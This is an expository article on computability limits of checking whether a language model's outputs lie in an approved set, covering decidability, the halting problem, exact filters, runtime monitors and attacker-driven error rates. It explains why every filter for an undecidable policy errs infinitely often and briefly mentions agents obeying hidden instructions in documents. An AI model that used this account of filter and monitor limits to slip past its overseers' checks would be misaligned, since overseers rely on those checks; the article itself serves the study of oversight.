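# Verifying that a learned system's outputs lie in an approved set

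## Listing a set of strings and deciding membership in it

Output verification means establishing that a system produces only text that someone has approved. The system is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on a great deal of text and writes replies to prompts, though most of the theory applies to any program that takes a request and returns text. An overseer may want to check a single reply before anyone reads it, or to know before anyone uses the model that it could never give a forbidden reply.

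Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems algorithms can solve, establishes limits on what either kind of check can achieve. The most important distinction is between listing a set and deciding membership in it. For some sets, an algorithm can list all the members one after another, but no algorithm can take an arbitrary item and correctly report whether it belongs. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, defined an idealised computing machine and proved that no such machine can answer certain questions about machines of this kind. Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, developed a theory specifically about listing and deciding.

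### Strings, generators and approved sets

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other symbols from a fixed, finite vocabulary. A string is a finite sequence of tokens. There are infinitely many strings, because any string can be extended by one more token, but only finitely many of each length. A simple rule can therefore put them all in one row, starting with the empty string, then the strings of one token in dictionary order, then those of two tokens, and so on. If the vocabulary holds only the letters a and b, the row begins with the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aaa. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ strings of twenty tokens, far too many to write out, but the theory needs only the rule for ordering them. Because every string has a number in the row, theorems that Post stated for sets of positive integers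 also hold for sets of strings.

A generator is a procedure that turns a prompt and random choices into an output string and always stops. A language model that stops at a length limit is one example. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, write a generator as a computable function $G(u, r)$, where $u$ is the prompt and $r$, the seed, is a string that fixes all the random choices. The same prompt and seed always give the same reply, so two runs on one prompt can differ only if their seeds differ.

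The approved set is the set of strings that a policy permits a model to output, and every other string is forbidden. The set is an input to the mathematics, so a proof that a model stays inside it does not show whether the people who wrote the policy chose the right set.

Suppose a railway company runs an assistant for travellers, and its policy approves exactly those sentences that name a departure in the current timetable. A traveller who looks up the reply "the 07:42 to Leeds" is answering a membership question, which is whether one given string is in the approved set. Before launch, a manager may want to know whether the assistant could ever name a train that does not run, for any request and any seed. That is an inclusion question, which is whether every string a generator can produce is in the approved set. Looking up one reply takes the traveller half a minute, but the manager could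 look up replies all year without covering every request.

### Decidable sets and enumerable sets

A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given string is in the set. A set is enumerable if some algorithm lists its members so that each appears after a finite time. The older literature uses "recursive" and "recursively enumerable" for these, and much recent work uses "computable" and "computably enumerable".

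In Post's formal version, a set of positive integers is decidable when some computable function has the value 2 for every member and 1 for every non-member. It is enumerable when there is a computable function $f$ whose values $f(1), f(2), f(3), \ldots$ make up the set (by convention, he also counts the empty set as enumerable). The list can be in any order and may repeat entries, but the algorithm must never list a non-member and cannot remove an entry once it is listed.

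Both definitions depend on what counts as an algorithm. By 1944 there were several mathematical definitions, including Turing's machines, the recursive functions of Gödel and Kleene, and Post's rules for rewriting strings, and logicians had proved them equivalent. The claim that they capture everything a person or a computer could do by following fixed rules is not a theorem. Turing conceded that any argument for it ultimately appeals to intuition, while Post thought the evidence overwhelming and preferred to call it a law. The impossibility results in this field apply to anything that runs on an ordinary digital computer, including neural networks, even if this claim is false. Extending them to all possible methods requires assuming it.

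Amer and colleagues define an enumerable set as the set of inputs on which some machine halts, which is equivalent to the definition by listing. Given a lister, one can build a machine that takes a string, reads the list, and halts when the string appears. Conversely, given a machine, one can build a lister that works in rounds, a method logicians call dovetailing. In round $n$, the lister runs the machine for $n$ steps on each of the first $n$ strings in the row and writes down every string on which the machine has halted. Any string on which the machine halts gets a long enough run in some round. The rounds are needed because a lister that ran the machine to completion on one string before starting the next might run forever on a string for which the machine never halts.

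Every decidable set is enumerable, because an algorithm can go through all strings in order, test each one, and list those that pass. Some enumerable sets are not decidable.

### What a list leaves open

Suppose an overseer has a program that lists the approved set and wants to check whether a model's output, the string $w$, is in it. If $w$ appears on line 12, the overseer knows it is approved. If $w$ hasn't appeared after a million lines, it may be on the next line, or it may be forbidden and never appear. Reading another million lines without finding $w$ leaves the same uncertainty, so the overseer can use the list to confirm that a string is approved but never that it is forbidden.

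The overseer has no deadline by which $w$ must appear in the list. If the overseer could compute from $w$ a line number by which $w$ must appear if it ever does, it could read that far and stop, and the set would be decidable. So when a set is enumerable but undecidable, every computable deadline fails for some members. Even if the overseer reads a billion lines for every token in $w$, or a number of lines that grows as a tower of exponentials in the length of $w$, some members will appear later. A faster computer does not help, because the overseer still would not know when to stop.

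In two cases, though, a list is enough.

Post proved that a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement (everything outside it) are enumerable. If we can list both the approved strings and the forbidden ones, we can alternate between the two lists and compare each entry with a given string $w$. Since $w$ is either approved or forbidden, it must appear on one of the lists after finitely many entries, and that list gives the answer. Conversely, if we have a decision algorithm, we can produce both lists by testing every string in turn. Post found only part of this theorem in earlier work, in a corollary of Rosser's.

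The procedure always ends, but nobody can generally say in advance how long it will take. It requires that the two lists together cover every string. A firm's lists of permitted and banned phrases do not meet this requirement, because almost all strings are on neither list.

The two-lists theorem implies that if some algorithm lists the approved strings but no algorithm decides membership in the set, then no algorithm can list the forbidden strings.

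**The list comes in order of length.** Suppose no string on the list ever follows a longer one. The overseer reads until either $w$ or a longer string appears. If a longer string appears first, $w$ is forbidden, because it can no longer appear. If the approved set is infinite, one of the two must happen, because only finitely many strings are as short as $w$. Post credits Kleene with the version for numbers. If a list gives the members of an infinite set in increasing order, the first $n$ entries are enough to test $n$, since every later entry is larger than $n$. Conversely, if membership is decidable, testing all strings in order of length and listing the approved ones produces an ordered list. So if a set is enumerable but undecidable, short strings keep appearing after longer ones on every list of it, with no computable limit to how late.

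A program that lists a finite set may output nothing after the last entry, without indicating that the list is complete. Every finite set is still decidable, because an algorithm can store the whole set and compare a given string with its members. Post warns in a footnote that this proves only that the algorithm exists. It does not show that anyone can work out the members from a description of the set. For example, a set might have as its only member "yes" if a certain long-running program eventually stops, and "no" if it does not. One of two trivial algorithms decides this set, but identifying the right one requires knowing whether the program stops.

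Post also used ordered lists to show that every infinite enumerable set contains an infinite decidable set. The procedure reads the original list and keeps an entry only if it is longer than every entry kept so far. The kept entries form an infinite list in order of length, so membership among them is decidable. An overseer who has only an unordered list can therefore always switch to a smaller approved set that can be checked. However, the order of the original list determines which strings remain, and the procedure discards approved strings that appear after a longer one has been kept.

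### The halting set

The distinction between listing a set and deciding membership in it matters because some enumerable sets are not decidable. The standard example is the halting set. Programs are strings, so a program can take any program's text as input, including its own. The halting set contains the text of every program that eventually stops when run on its own text.

We can enumerate the set of programs that halt when run on their own text by working in rounds. In round $n$, we run each of the first $n$ programs on its own text for $n$ steps and write down those that have stopped. A diagonal argument shows that the set is undecidable. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) sets out this argument with two programs, $p$ and $q$.

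1. Suppose there were an algorithm $D$ that decides the halting set. Given the text of any program $p$, it returns "yes" if $p$ halts on input $p$ and "no" if $p$ runs forever on input $p$.
2. Use $D$ as a component of a new program $q$. On input $p$, the program $q$ first runs $D$ on $p$. If the result is "yes", $q$ goes into an endless loop. If the result is "no", $q$ halts at once.
3. For every program $p$, then, $q$ on input $p$ does the opposite of what $p$ does on input $p$.
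4. But $q$ is a program and has a text, so $p$ can be $q$ itself. By step 3, $q$ halts on input $q$ exactly when $q$ does not halt on input $q$.
5. That is a contradiction. The endless loop and the test on the result are ordinary programming, so the fault can only be in the assumption that $D$ exists.

The name "diagonal" comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every input text, in the same order. Each cell is marked "halts" or "runs forever", and the diagonal cells record what each program does when given its own text. Program $q$ would have a row that reverses every diagonal entry, so its row would differ from every row in the table in at least one cell. Its row therefore could not be in the table, which is a contradiction because the table has a row for every program.

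By the two-lists theorem, no algorithm lists exactly the programs that run forever on their own text. Post proved a stronger result for a closely related set, showing that from any attempt at such a list one can compute a member it omits. His construction carries over to the halting set as follows. Let $L$ be any algorithm that lists only programs that run forever on their own text, and let $q$ be the program that, on input $x$, runs $L$ and halts as soon as $x$ appears on the list. If $q$ halted on its own text, it would be on the list, which contains only programs that run forever on their own text. So $q$ runs forever on its own text, and it is missing from the list, because otherwise it would halt. One may add $q$ to $L$, but the same construction then gives a program missing from the longer list. Post called enumerable sets whose complements have this property creative.

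The theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. It does not show that any particular program's behaviour is impossible to determine, and many programs clearly halt or clearly run forever. Turing noted that no general process can recognise the property he studied, but that whole classes of machines can often be shown to have it. He also left open the possibility that any given number of individual cases could be settled one after another, with new methods from time to time, though "not by a uniform process".

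The theorem Turing proved in 1936 is not quite the one that textbooks attribute to him. His machines print digits, and he called a machine circle-free if it goes on printing them forever. He proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine is circle-free, and derived from this that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, say 0. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) supports Copeland's 2004 observation that the halting problem was named, and apparently first stated, in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing's result about printing is, if anything, a more direct precursor to output verification than the halting problem, since whether a program will ever emit a forbidden symbol is a question about its outputs.

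### The provable theorems of arithmetic

A second example, the set of theorems of a formal system for arithmetic, is more like an approved set that someone might want. It would suit a model that should assert only what it could in principle prove. The formal system consists of a language for statements about the whole numbers, a set of axioms that an algorithm can recognise, and mechanical rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The theorems are the statements that have proofs.

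The theorems are enumerable because checking whether a string is a correct proof is mechanical. An algorithm can go through all strings in order, check each one, and write down the last line of every string that passes. Turing described such a machine in a footnote. He treated each proof as the result of a series of choices between 0 and 1, so that every proof has a number, and had the machine carry out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on. Post likewise treated the assertions of any symbolic logic as a generated set.

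The set of theorems is not decidable, provided that the axioms are strong enough to reproduce calculations and prove nothing false. Gödel's coding technique turns the claim "program $p$ halts on input $p$" into a statement about whole numbers. If $p$ halts, its run is a finite calculation that the axioms can verify step by step, so the statement is a theorem. If $p$ runs forever, the statement is false, so it is not a theorem. An algorithm that decided which statements are theorems would therefore decide the halting set, which no algorithm can do. Turing used a similar reduction for pure logic. He matched every machine with a formula so that a general test for provability would also decide a question about machines that he had already proved undecidable. Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem, which asked for such a test, therefore has no solution.

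Turing also remarked that the two-lists method would decide provability in a consistent system if, for every statement, either it or its negation were provable. One could run the machine that lists all theorems and wait for one of the two to appear. But Gödel had shown in 1931 that in the usual formal systems some statements are neither provable nor refutable, and for those the wait would never end.

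The provable statements of arithmetic and the true ones are different sets, and a policy that confuses them changes whether an overseer can have a list to work from. An algorithm can list the provable statements, but no algorithm can list exactly the true ones. If one could, it would eventually produce either a given statement or its negation, so truth would be decidable, and so would the halting set. Amer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Gödel's theorem and add that no algorithm lists the false statements either. Provable statements are also easy to check once someone supplies a proof, although finding the proof is hard.

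### The outputs of a generator

The possible outputs of any generator form an enumerable set. We can list them by ordering all pairs of a prompt $u$ and a seed $r$ by combined length, running the generator on each pair in turn, and writing down the output $G(u, r)$. Only finitely many pairs have any given combined length, so the search reaches every pair after finitely many runs. Each run ends because a generator always stops, so every string the generator can produce appears after finite time. Amer and colleagues use this search in their proofs. Anyone who can run the model and control its prompt and seed can carry out the search without knowing how the model works. Holding the prompt fixed and varying only the seed lists the possible replies to that prompt. For a program that sometimes fails to stop, dovetailing the runs gives the same result.

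The same search does not, in general, decide which strings a generator can produce. Suppose a generator takes a prompt consisting of a program $p$ and a number $t$, and runs $p$ on its own text for $t$ steps. If $p$ halts within that time, the generator outputs $p$; otherwise it outputs a fixed program that is known to halt on its own text. This generator is simple to write and stops on every prompt, and its possible outputs are exactly the members of the halting set. So even for some simple, fully transparent generators, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary string is a possible output. Using a different listing algorithm in the same construction, one can build a generator whose output set is any given non-empty enumerable set. Learned models with a fixed length limit have finitely many possible outputs, so this result does not apply to them, but there can be as many as $10^{100}$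 replies of twenty tokens, which is too many to go through in practice.

A model lists strings, but an overseer needs an algorithm that decides whether a given string is in the approved set. A filter, which reads a finished output and either passes or blocks it, must also handle forbidden strings, and a program that lists approved strings can never confirm that a string is forbidden, however long it runs. The inclusion question, whether all of a generator's possible outputs are approved, is harder still, because Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the halting result to nearly every question about what programs compute. An overseer who has only some examples of approved strings lacks even a program to list the rest.

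## When a filter can judge every single output correctly

A filter must pass or block each finished output in finite time, and it may also use the prompt to decide. A sound filter blocks every forbidden output, a permissive filter passes every approved one, and an exact filter does both. Blocking everything is trivially sound and passing everything is trivially permissive, so the difficulty is in achieving both properties with one algorithm.

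Amer and colleagues state precisely when a filter can judge every output of a model correctly, including when the filter can read the prompt. That precise statement is their contribution, since they say the results themselves follow from older theorems of Turing, Gödel and Rice. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

### The exact-filter theorem

A generator is full if every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and some seed. By the theorem, an exact filter exists for a full generator if and only if the approved set is decidable.

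If the approved set is decidable, a filter that runs the decision algorithm on each output is exact. The converse is harder to prove because the filter may use the prompt. An exact filter has to be right only about outputs that the generator can give to that prompt. It may accept or reject any other string, so we cannot test whether a string is approved by pairing it with an arbitrary prompt. The proof avoids this problem in four steps.

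1. Given a string $w$, go through all pairs of a prompt and a seed until some pair produces $w$. The generator is full, so the search ends.
2. Take the prompt $u$ from that pair. The generator can give $w$ as a reply to $u$, so the filter's verdict on this combination must be correct.
3. Run the exact filter on $u$ and $w$. It passes $w$ if $w$ is approved and blocks it if $w$ is forbidden.
4. These steps take finite time and give the right answer for every $w$, so together they decide the approved set.

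An undecidable approved set therefore has no exact filter. The theorem applies to any filtering algorithm that always finishes, whether it is a list of rules, a trained classifier or a second language model.

The second part of the theorem is that if the approved set is undecidable, every filter used as in the proof above errs on infinitely many strings. Suppose some filter gave the wrong verdict on only finitely many. We could store those strings in a table and reverse the verdict on each of them. The corrected procedure would decide the approved set, which is impossible. A sound filter never passes a forbidden string, so it must block infinitely many approved ones. Likewise, a permissive filter passes infinitely many forbidden strings.

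A developer who finds a wrong verdict can fix it by adding that string to a list of exceptions. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) makes the same point about programs that test whether other programs halt and answer "I don't know" when they cannot tell. Every such tester fails on infinitely many programs, but for any given program, one can build a tester with the right answer written in. A developer can therefore correct a filter's verdict on any single output, but no finite number of these corrections will make the filter exact.

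Letting the filter toss coins doesn't help either. Amer and colleagues show that if the approved set is undecidable, every randomised filter that always finishes gives the wrong verdict on some output with probability at least one half. For a given prompt and output, the possible sequences of tosses form a tree that splits in two at each toss and has no infinite branch. By König's lemma, such a tree is finite, so an algorithm can search all of it to compute the exact probability that the filter blocks the output. If the correct verdict always had a probability above one half, choosing the likelier verdict would give an exact filter that needs no coins, which is impossible for an undecidable set.

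Fullness is a strong assumption. A model that stops at a length limit does not satisfy it, and an exact filter for such a model always exists in principle. However, the impossibility half of the theorem requires only that, for every program $e$, the generator can produce a certain string, computable from $e$, that is forbidden exactly when $e$ halts on its own text (or approved exactly when it does). An exact filter could then solve the halting problem by judging those strings. Amer and colleagues caution that giving a model unlimited memory does not prove that it can produce these strings, so that claim needs a separate argument.

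The filter theorem is closely related to a result in computer security. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) observed that mechanisms that accept or reject a program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. This follows directly from their definitions. The filter theorem extends the result to text of any kind, and the search for a matching prompt is the only step that is not immediate.

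### Four kinds of policy

According to the theorem, whether a filter can judge every output correctly depends on whether the policy is decidable. Amer and colleagues consider policies based on an output's wording, its truth, its behavior when run as a program, or its effect on a recipient.

A policy about wording might forbid every output that contains a banned phrase. If the banned phrases form a regular language, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise them, then another such machine can check a whole text by reading each symbol once. Every finite list of phrases is regular. Regular rules can also depend on context, for example by forbidding a word unless a certain other word comes immediately after it. Rules about correctly nested brackets require a more powerful kind of grammar, called context-free, but they are also decidable. All these policies therefore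 have exact filters. However, an exact filter enforces only the rules as written, so a policy that bans certain phrases still allows the same information in different words.

A policy might forbid every false statement of arithmetic and allow every true one. No algorithm can list all the true statements or all the false ones, so no filter can enforce this policy exactly. Some policies against falsehood are decidable. Truth is decidable for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, and the railway company's policy only requires comparing a sentence with a finite timetable. A developer cannot avoid the problem with arithmetic by building a generator that produces only true statements, because the generator would leave out infinitely many truths. An algorithm can list the generator's outputs, so if only finitely many truths were missing, an algorithm could add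 them and list every truth, which is impossible.

Models also write programs, and a policy might judge a program by its behaviour. Amer and colleagues treat a program as a machine that performs a sequence of actions, such as sending a command to a device or writing to a file. They call a policy behavioural if it treats two programs alike whenever both perform the same actions on every input. They prove that every behavioural policy that approves some programs and forbids others is undecidable. Their proof extends Rice's theorem from the results that programs return to the actions they perform, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

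To prove this, suppose the policy approves programs that never do anything, and let $q$ be a forbidden program, such as one that deletes a database. Given any program $e$, we can write a new program that first runs $e$ on $e$'s own text without performing any action and then, if that run ends, does whatever $q$ does. If $e$ halts on its own text, the new program deletes the database and is forbidden. If $e$ runs forever, the new program never acts and is approved. An exact filter could therefore be used to determine whether any program $e$ halts on its own text, which no algorithm can do. If the policy forbids programs that never do anything, the same construction works with an approved program as $q$.

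A less artificial example is a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and deletes the database if it finds one. The filter cannot judge this program correctly without settling the conjecture.

An algorithm can dovetail the runs of all programs and list those that perform a harmful action, so by the two-lists theorem no algorithm can list the safe ones. Waiting can therefore confirm only that a program is forbidden, whereas with the provable statements of arithmetic it could confirm that a string was approved.

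Some related policies are decidable. A policy that forbids harmful actions only during the first million steps has an exact filter, because the filter can run each program for a million steps. An exact filter is also possible if the generator writes only programs that stop within a number of steps computable from their text, because the filter can run each program until it stops. Restricting the programs' format is not enough if they can still compute as much as before.

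Finally, an output can do harm through whoever receives it. Amer and colleagues describe a recipient as a function from messages to sequences of actions. A recipient is "instructable" if some algorithm can turn any program into a message that makes the recipient perform exactly that program's actions. For an instructable recipient, the set of harmful messages is undecidable, because a message can contain the program constructed in the proof above. The recipient need not be a computer program.

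As Amer and colleagues state, the theorem is not about persuading people. An instructable recipient carries out any program without error or refusal and has unlimited time and memory, unlike a person. A swindler talking someone into a bad investment shows that some messages cause harm, but undecidability would require an infinite family of messages whose effects on that person follow the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Whether harmful persuasion is easy or hard to detect is a question for experiments. Similarly, an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a document is vulnerable to manipulation, but it is not necessarily a perfect interpreter of every program.

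### Running a program for T steps

A sound filter for an undecidable policy is often easy to write. Suppose a policy approves exactly those programs that never perform a harmful action when run without input. A sound filter can run each program in isolation for at most $T$ steps, pass those that stop within that limit without performing a harmful action, and block the rest.

This filter is sound because it passes a program only after observing the complete run. The program is deterministic and reads no input, so it will perform the same actions when a user runs it. If programs could read input, the filter would have to try every input. There would still be finitely many cases, because a program can read at most $T$ symbols within $T$ steps. We can prove by hand that this filter is sound, even though no algorithm can check the soundness of filters in general.

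The filter wrongly blocks harmless programs that need more time. Suppose $T$ is one million. A program that counts to two million and then stops is harmless, but the filter blocks it. Raising $T$ to ten million fixes that error, but the filter still blocks a program that counts to twenty million. For any value of $T$, it also blocks a program that prints the same greeting over and over, because that program never stops.

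A better filter could recognise the greeting program. If a program returns to the same point in its code with exactly the same memory contents, it will repeat the same cycle forever, so the filter can pass the program if it has done nothing harmful by then. Valmari describes a halting tester that combines this check with a limit of $9^{9^n}$ steps, where $n$ is the combined length of the program and its input. The tester still fails on infinitely many programs, even though its limit is too large for anyone to run it in practice, at about $2 \times 10^{77}$ steps for $n = 2$.

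No algorithm can compute a long enough time limit from the text of each program, for the same reason that a computable deadline for reading a list fails. For any program $e$, we can write a harmless program that runs $e$ on $e$'s own text, performs no actions, and stops if $e$ stops. A computable limit long enough for every harmless program that stops would therefore let us decide the halting set. Any computable limit is too short for infinitely many harmless programs that stop, because if there were only finitely many exceptions, we could raise the limit for each of them and get a computable limit that works for all.

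Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, ask how long it takes for all but a given fraction of the halting programs up to a certain length to halt. They express the answer using the busy beaver function, which in one common version gives the longest time any program of a given length runs before halting. This function eventually exceeds every computable function.

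Hamlen and colleagues call a check of this kind a conservative approximation. Their example is a policy that programs must eventually terminate, which a mechanism enforces by accepting only programs that terminate within 100 steps. The mechanism prevents every violation, but it enforces a stricter policy than the original and rejects slower programs that would eventually terminate.

### Monitoring actions as they happen

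A filter has to predict what a program will do, while a monitor watches the program's actions as it runs and can stop it before the next one. A monitor can therefore enforce some policies exactly even when no filter can correctly judge every program from its text.

A monitor can enforce the policy against deleting the customer database by checking each action just before it happens. If the action would delete the database, the monitor stops the program. Otherwise, it lets the program continue. No deletion ever takes place, and the monitor never stops a program that was not about to delete the database. The program that searches for a counterexample may run for years under this monitor without anyone learning whether the conjecture is true, because the check doesn't depend on the answer.

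Amer and colleagues prove a general version. The policy divides finite sequences of actions into approved and forbidden ones, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. An exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence is forbidden. If the policy forbids a specific harmful action, the algorithm only has to check whether the sequence contains it.

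This advantage disappears when the harmful action is the delivery of a text. A monitor can detect that a chatbot is about to send a reply, but if the policy forbids replies that make false claims about arithmetic, the monitor has to judge the reply before it goes out, just as a filter would. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor is exact when the violation is delivering a string from an undecidable set. If the text is a program that another machine will run, a second monitor on that machine can still stop the harmful action there. They conclude that where exact enforcement matters, it is better to control an agent's actions than to judge in advance the text that requests them. This advice is sensible for agents that run code or use tools, but it does little for a model that only answers questions.

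*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a run and nothing later can undo it. The monitor can judge only the steps taken so far, and the program might end at any moment. It therefore cannot allow steps that would violate the policy if the run ended there, even if later steps could make the whole run acceptable.

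One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and stop the program if it then tries to send a message. In another example, a monitor can ensure that a seller's program does nothing except provide the service once a customer has paid. It cannot ensure that the customer receives the service, because the program might stop, and a monitor that can only stop programs cannot prevent that. A monitor also cannot enforce rules against leaking information, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show this.

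Schneider also notes that, in practice, a monitor must observe every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be protected from tampering by the program. A rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. A monitor can enforce the rule if it counts execution steps instead of seconds. The forbidden action can also be hard to specify. A computer may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a rule against sending covers only those that its writer identified.

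Hamlen and colleagues, including Schneider, later showed that monitors cannot enforce some policies that fit the earlier theory, which researchers had thought described exactly the enforceable ones. Suppose a service lends a resource to programs. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program and cannot take it back. The policy requires every such announcement to be true. A monitor can detect a program using the resource after its announcement, but by then a second program may be using it too. To block a false announcement, the monitor would have to know whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. So to enforce a policy exactly, a monitor must be able to recognise a violation and stop the program in time to prevent the harm.

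A monitor that can prevent the harm may still leave a half-finished task for someone to undo, and its checks usually slow the program down. A filter finds the problem before the program does anything. Hamlen and colleagues therefore treat the choice between the two as partly an engineering question, even though monitors can enforce more policies.

### Many errors can still be rare

A filter that is wrong about infinitely many strings may still be wrong very rarely in use, and Amer and colleagues show that the exact-filter theorem implies no minimum average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, the probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the total. A filter that passes the approved strings in that set and blocks everything else is sound, because it passes only approved strings, and it blocks an approved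 output less than once in a thousand outputs on average. Such a filter exists for any error tolerance above zero and for every policy, decidable or not.

Building the filter requires finding out which strings in the set are approved. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can do this for every finite set, because it could then decide whether any string $w$ is approved by running on the set $\{w\}$. The argument therefore proves that accurate filters exist but doesn't provide a way to build them. Evaluators have to measure how often a real filter errs.

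Research on the halting problem shows how strongly an average depends on what one averages over. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, for one standard kind of Turing machine, an algorithm can decide halting for a share of programs that approaches 100 per cent as the programs get larger. Bienvenu and colleagues explain that the tape of these machines has an end, and most machines fall off it rather quickly. The argument does not work for machines whose tape extends in both directions, and that case was still open in 2015.

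Valmari gives a simpler example, an invented variant of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Programmers could write any C++ program in this language by adding spaces, yet almost all possible programs halt immediately, so a trivial test for halting is nearly always right. He describes this as "an anomaly stealing the result". For languages that let a program carry densely packed data at the end of its file, he uses earlier work by Nancy Lynch to show the opposite. Each such language has a fixed share, greater than zero, and every tester fails on at least that share of programs once it has to handle long enough ones. Neither result gives an error rate for the programs that people ask a model to write, because those are far from a random sample of all possible programs.

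A low average error also gives little protection against someone who looks for the filter's errors. Suppose an attacker accounts for a fraction $\alpha$ of all uses and gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and each such output causes a loss of at least $\lambda$. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however accurate the filter is for everyone else. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs £10,000, the expected loss is at least £5 per use. The same bound applies to decidable policies if the filter is imperfect. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate and the assumed kinds of use and attacker.

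Even when membership in the approved set is decidable, checking it can take too much computing time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, there can be cases where an exact filter exists but no efficient filter does.

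## Whether all the outputs of a model can be certified

Suppose a program takes an even number above 2 as its prompt and tries every way of writing it as a sum of two smaller numbers. It prints OK if it finds two primes, as in 10 = 3 + 7, and NO otherwise. The policy approves only the string OK. The membership question is trivial, because anyone can tell OK from NO. The program is a generator, because it has only finitely many sums to try for each number. The inclusion question is whether it always prints OK, which is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture has been open since 1742.

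Tomás Oliveira e Silva had checked the Goldbach conjecture up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ by 2013 (his project page is *Goldbach conjecture verification*). *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2*, a web page reviewing the evidence for that claim, gives the same figure, mentions a 2025 extension by the Gridbach project, and finds no accepted proof. *Empirical Verification of Goldbach’s Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion* (2025), a preprint without peer review, reports no exceptions up to $6 \times 10^{18}$, but it relies partly on probabilistic tests, which can occasionally classify a composite number as prime.

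An overseer of this program therefore has about two billion billion approved outputs but still no certificate. The policy is very simple, and the code can be read in a minute. The difficulty comes entirely from having to show that every output is approved.

### What a search can confirm

Suppose the approved set is decidable and the overseer wants a method that works for any generator. The overseer can list the generator's outputs and test each one. If the generator can produce a forbidden string, the search finds one after finitely many runs, and anyone can repeat the run that produced it to confirm the violation. If the generator complies, the search never ends, so it never certifies compliance.

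No algorithm can confirm compliance in general. Suppose the policy approves the string OK and forbids NO. For any program $e$, we can write a generator that takes a number $t$ as its prompt and runs $e$ on $e$'s own text for $t$ steps. It prints NO if $e$ has halted by then and OK otherwise. This generator always stops, and it complies exactly when $e$ never halts on its own text. An algorithm that could confirm the compliance of every compliant generator would therefore let us list the programs that run forever on their own text, which no algorithm can do. The same argument works for any policy that approves at least one string and forbids at least one.

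The search for violations also works for some undecidable policies, as long as an algorithm can list the forbidden strings. The overseer can alternate between running the generator and reading the list until an output matches an entry. For example, an algorithm can list the programs that perform a harmful action, so if a model can write such a program, a long enough search will find one. However, no search can confirm in general that a model writes only harmless programs.

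If an algorithm can list the approved strings but no algorithm can decide membership, the overseer can confirm neither compliance nor violation in general. The provable statements of arithmetic are an example of such a set. A generator that prints the same string $w$ for every prompt violates the policy exactly if $w$ is forbidden, so an algorithm that confirmed every violation would let us list the forbidden strings. By the two-lists theorem, the approved set would then be decidable, contrary to assumption. Compliance cannot be confirmed either, by the argument with $e$.

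Logicians grade questions of this sort by the quantifiers needed to state them, in a scheme called the arithmetical hierarchy. A $\Sigma_1$ statement says that there is some $n$ that passes a check an algorithm can carry out. A $\Pi_1$ statement says that every $n$ passes such a check, and a $\Pi_2$ statement says that for every $m$ there is an $n$ such that the pair passes. For a generator $G$ and a decidable approved set $A$, the inclusion question is

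$$\forall u\, \forall r:\; G(u,r) \in A,$$

which is $\Pi_1$. If $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ is a list of the forbidden strings, the question is whether $G(u,r) \neq b_n$ for all $u$, $r$ and $n$, which is also $\Pi_1$. If instead $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ is a list of the approved strings, the question becomes

$$\forall u\, \forall r\, \exists n:\; G(u,r) = a_n,$$

which is $\Pi_2$.

The construction with $e$ shows that the first two cases are as hard as any $\Pi_1$ question. For provable statements, the question is as hard as any $\Pi_2$ question. Given a program $e$, let the generator take a number $x$ and print the statement "program $e$ halts on input $x$". If the axioms can reproduce calculations and prove nothing false, this statement is provable exactly when $e$ halts on $x$. The generator therefore complies exactly when $e$ halts on every input, and deciding whether a program halts on every input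 is a standard example of the hardest $\Pi_2$ questions. Even an overseer with an oracle for the halting problem would have no algorithm for deciding whether such generators comply.

These levels stay the same for programs that sometimes run forever, because a run with no output violates nothing and the overseer can dovetail the runs. But whether a program is a generator, meaning that it stops on every prompt and seed, is already a $\Pi_2$ question.

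### Rice's theorem and the soundness of filters

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 concerns properties of what a program computes, including compliance with a policy. What a program computes is determined by which output it gives for each input and on which inputs it runs forever. If two programs compute the same thing, either both have such a property or both lack it, even if their texts differ. The theorem states that if some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether it has the property.

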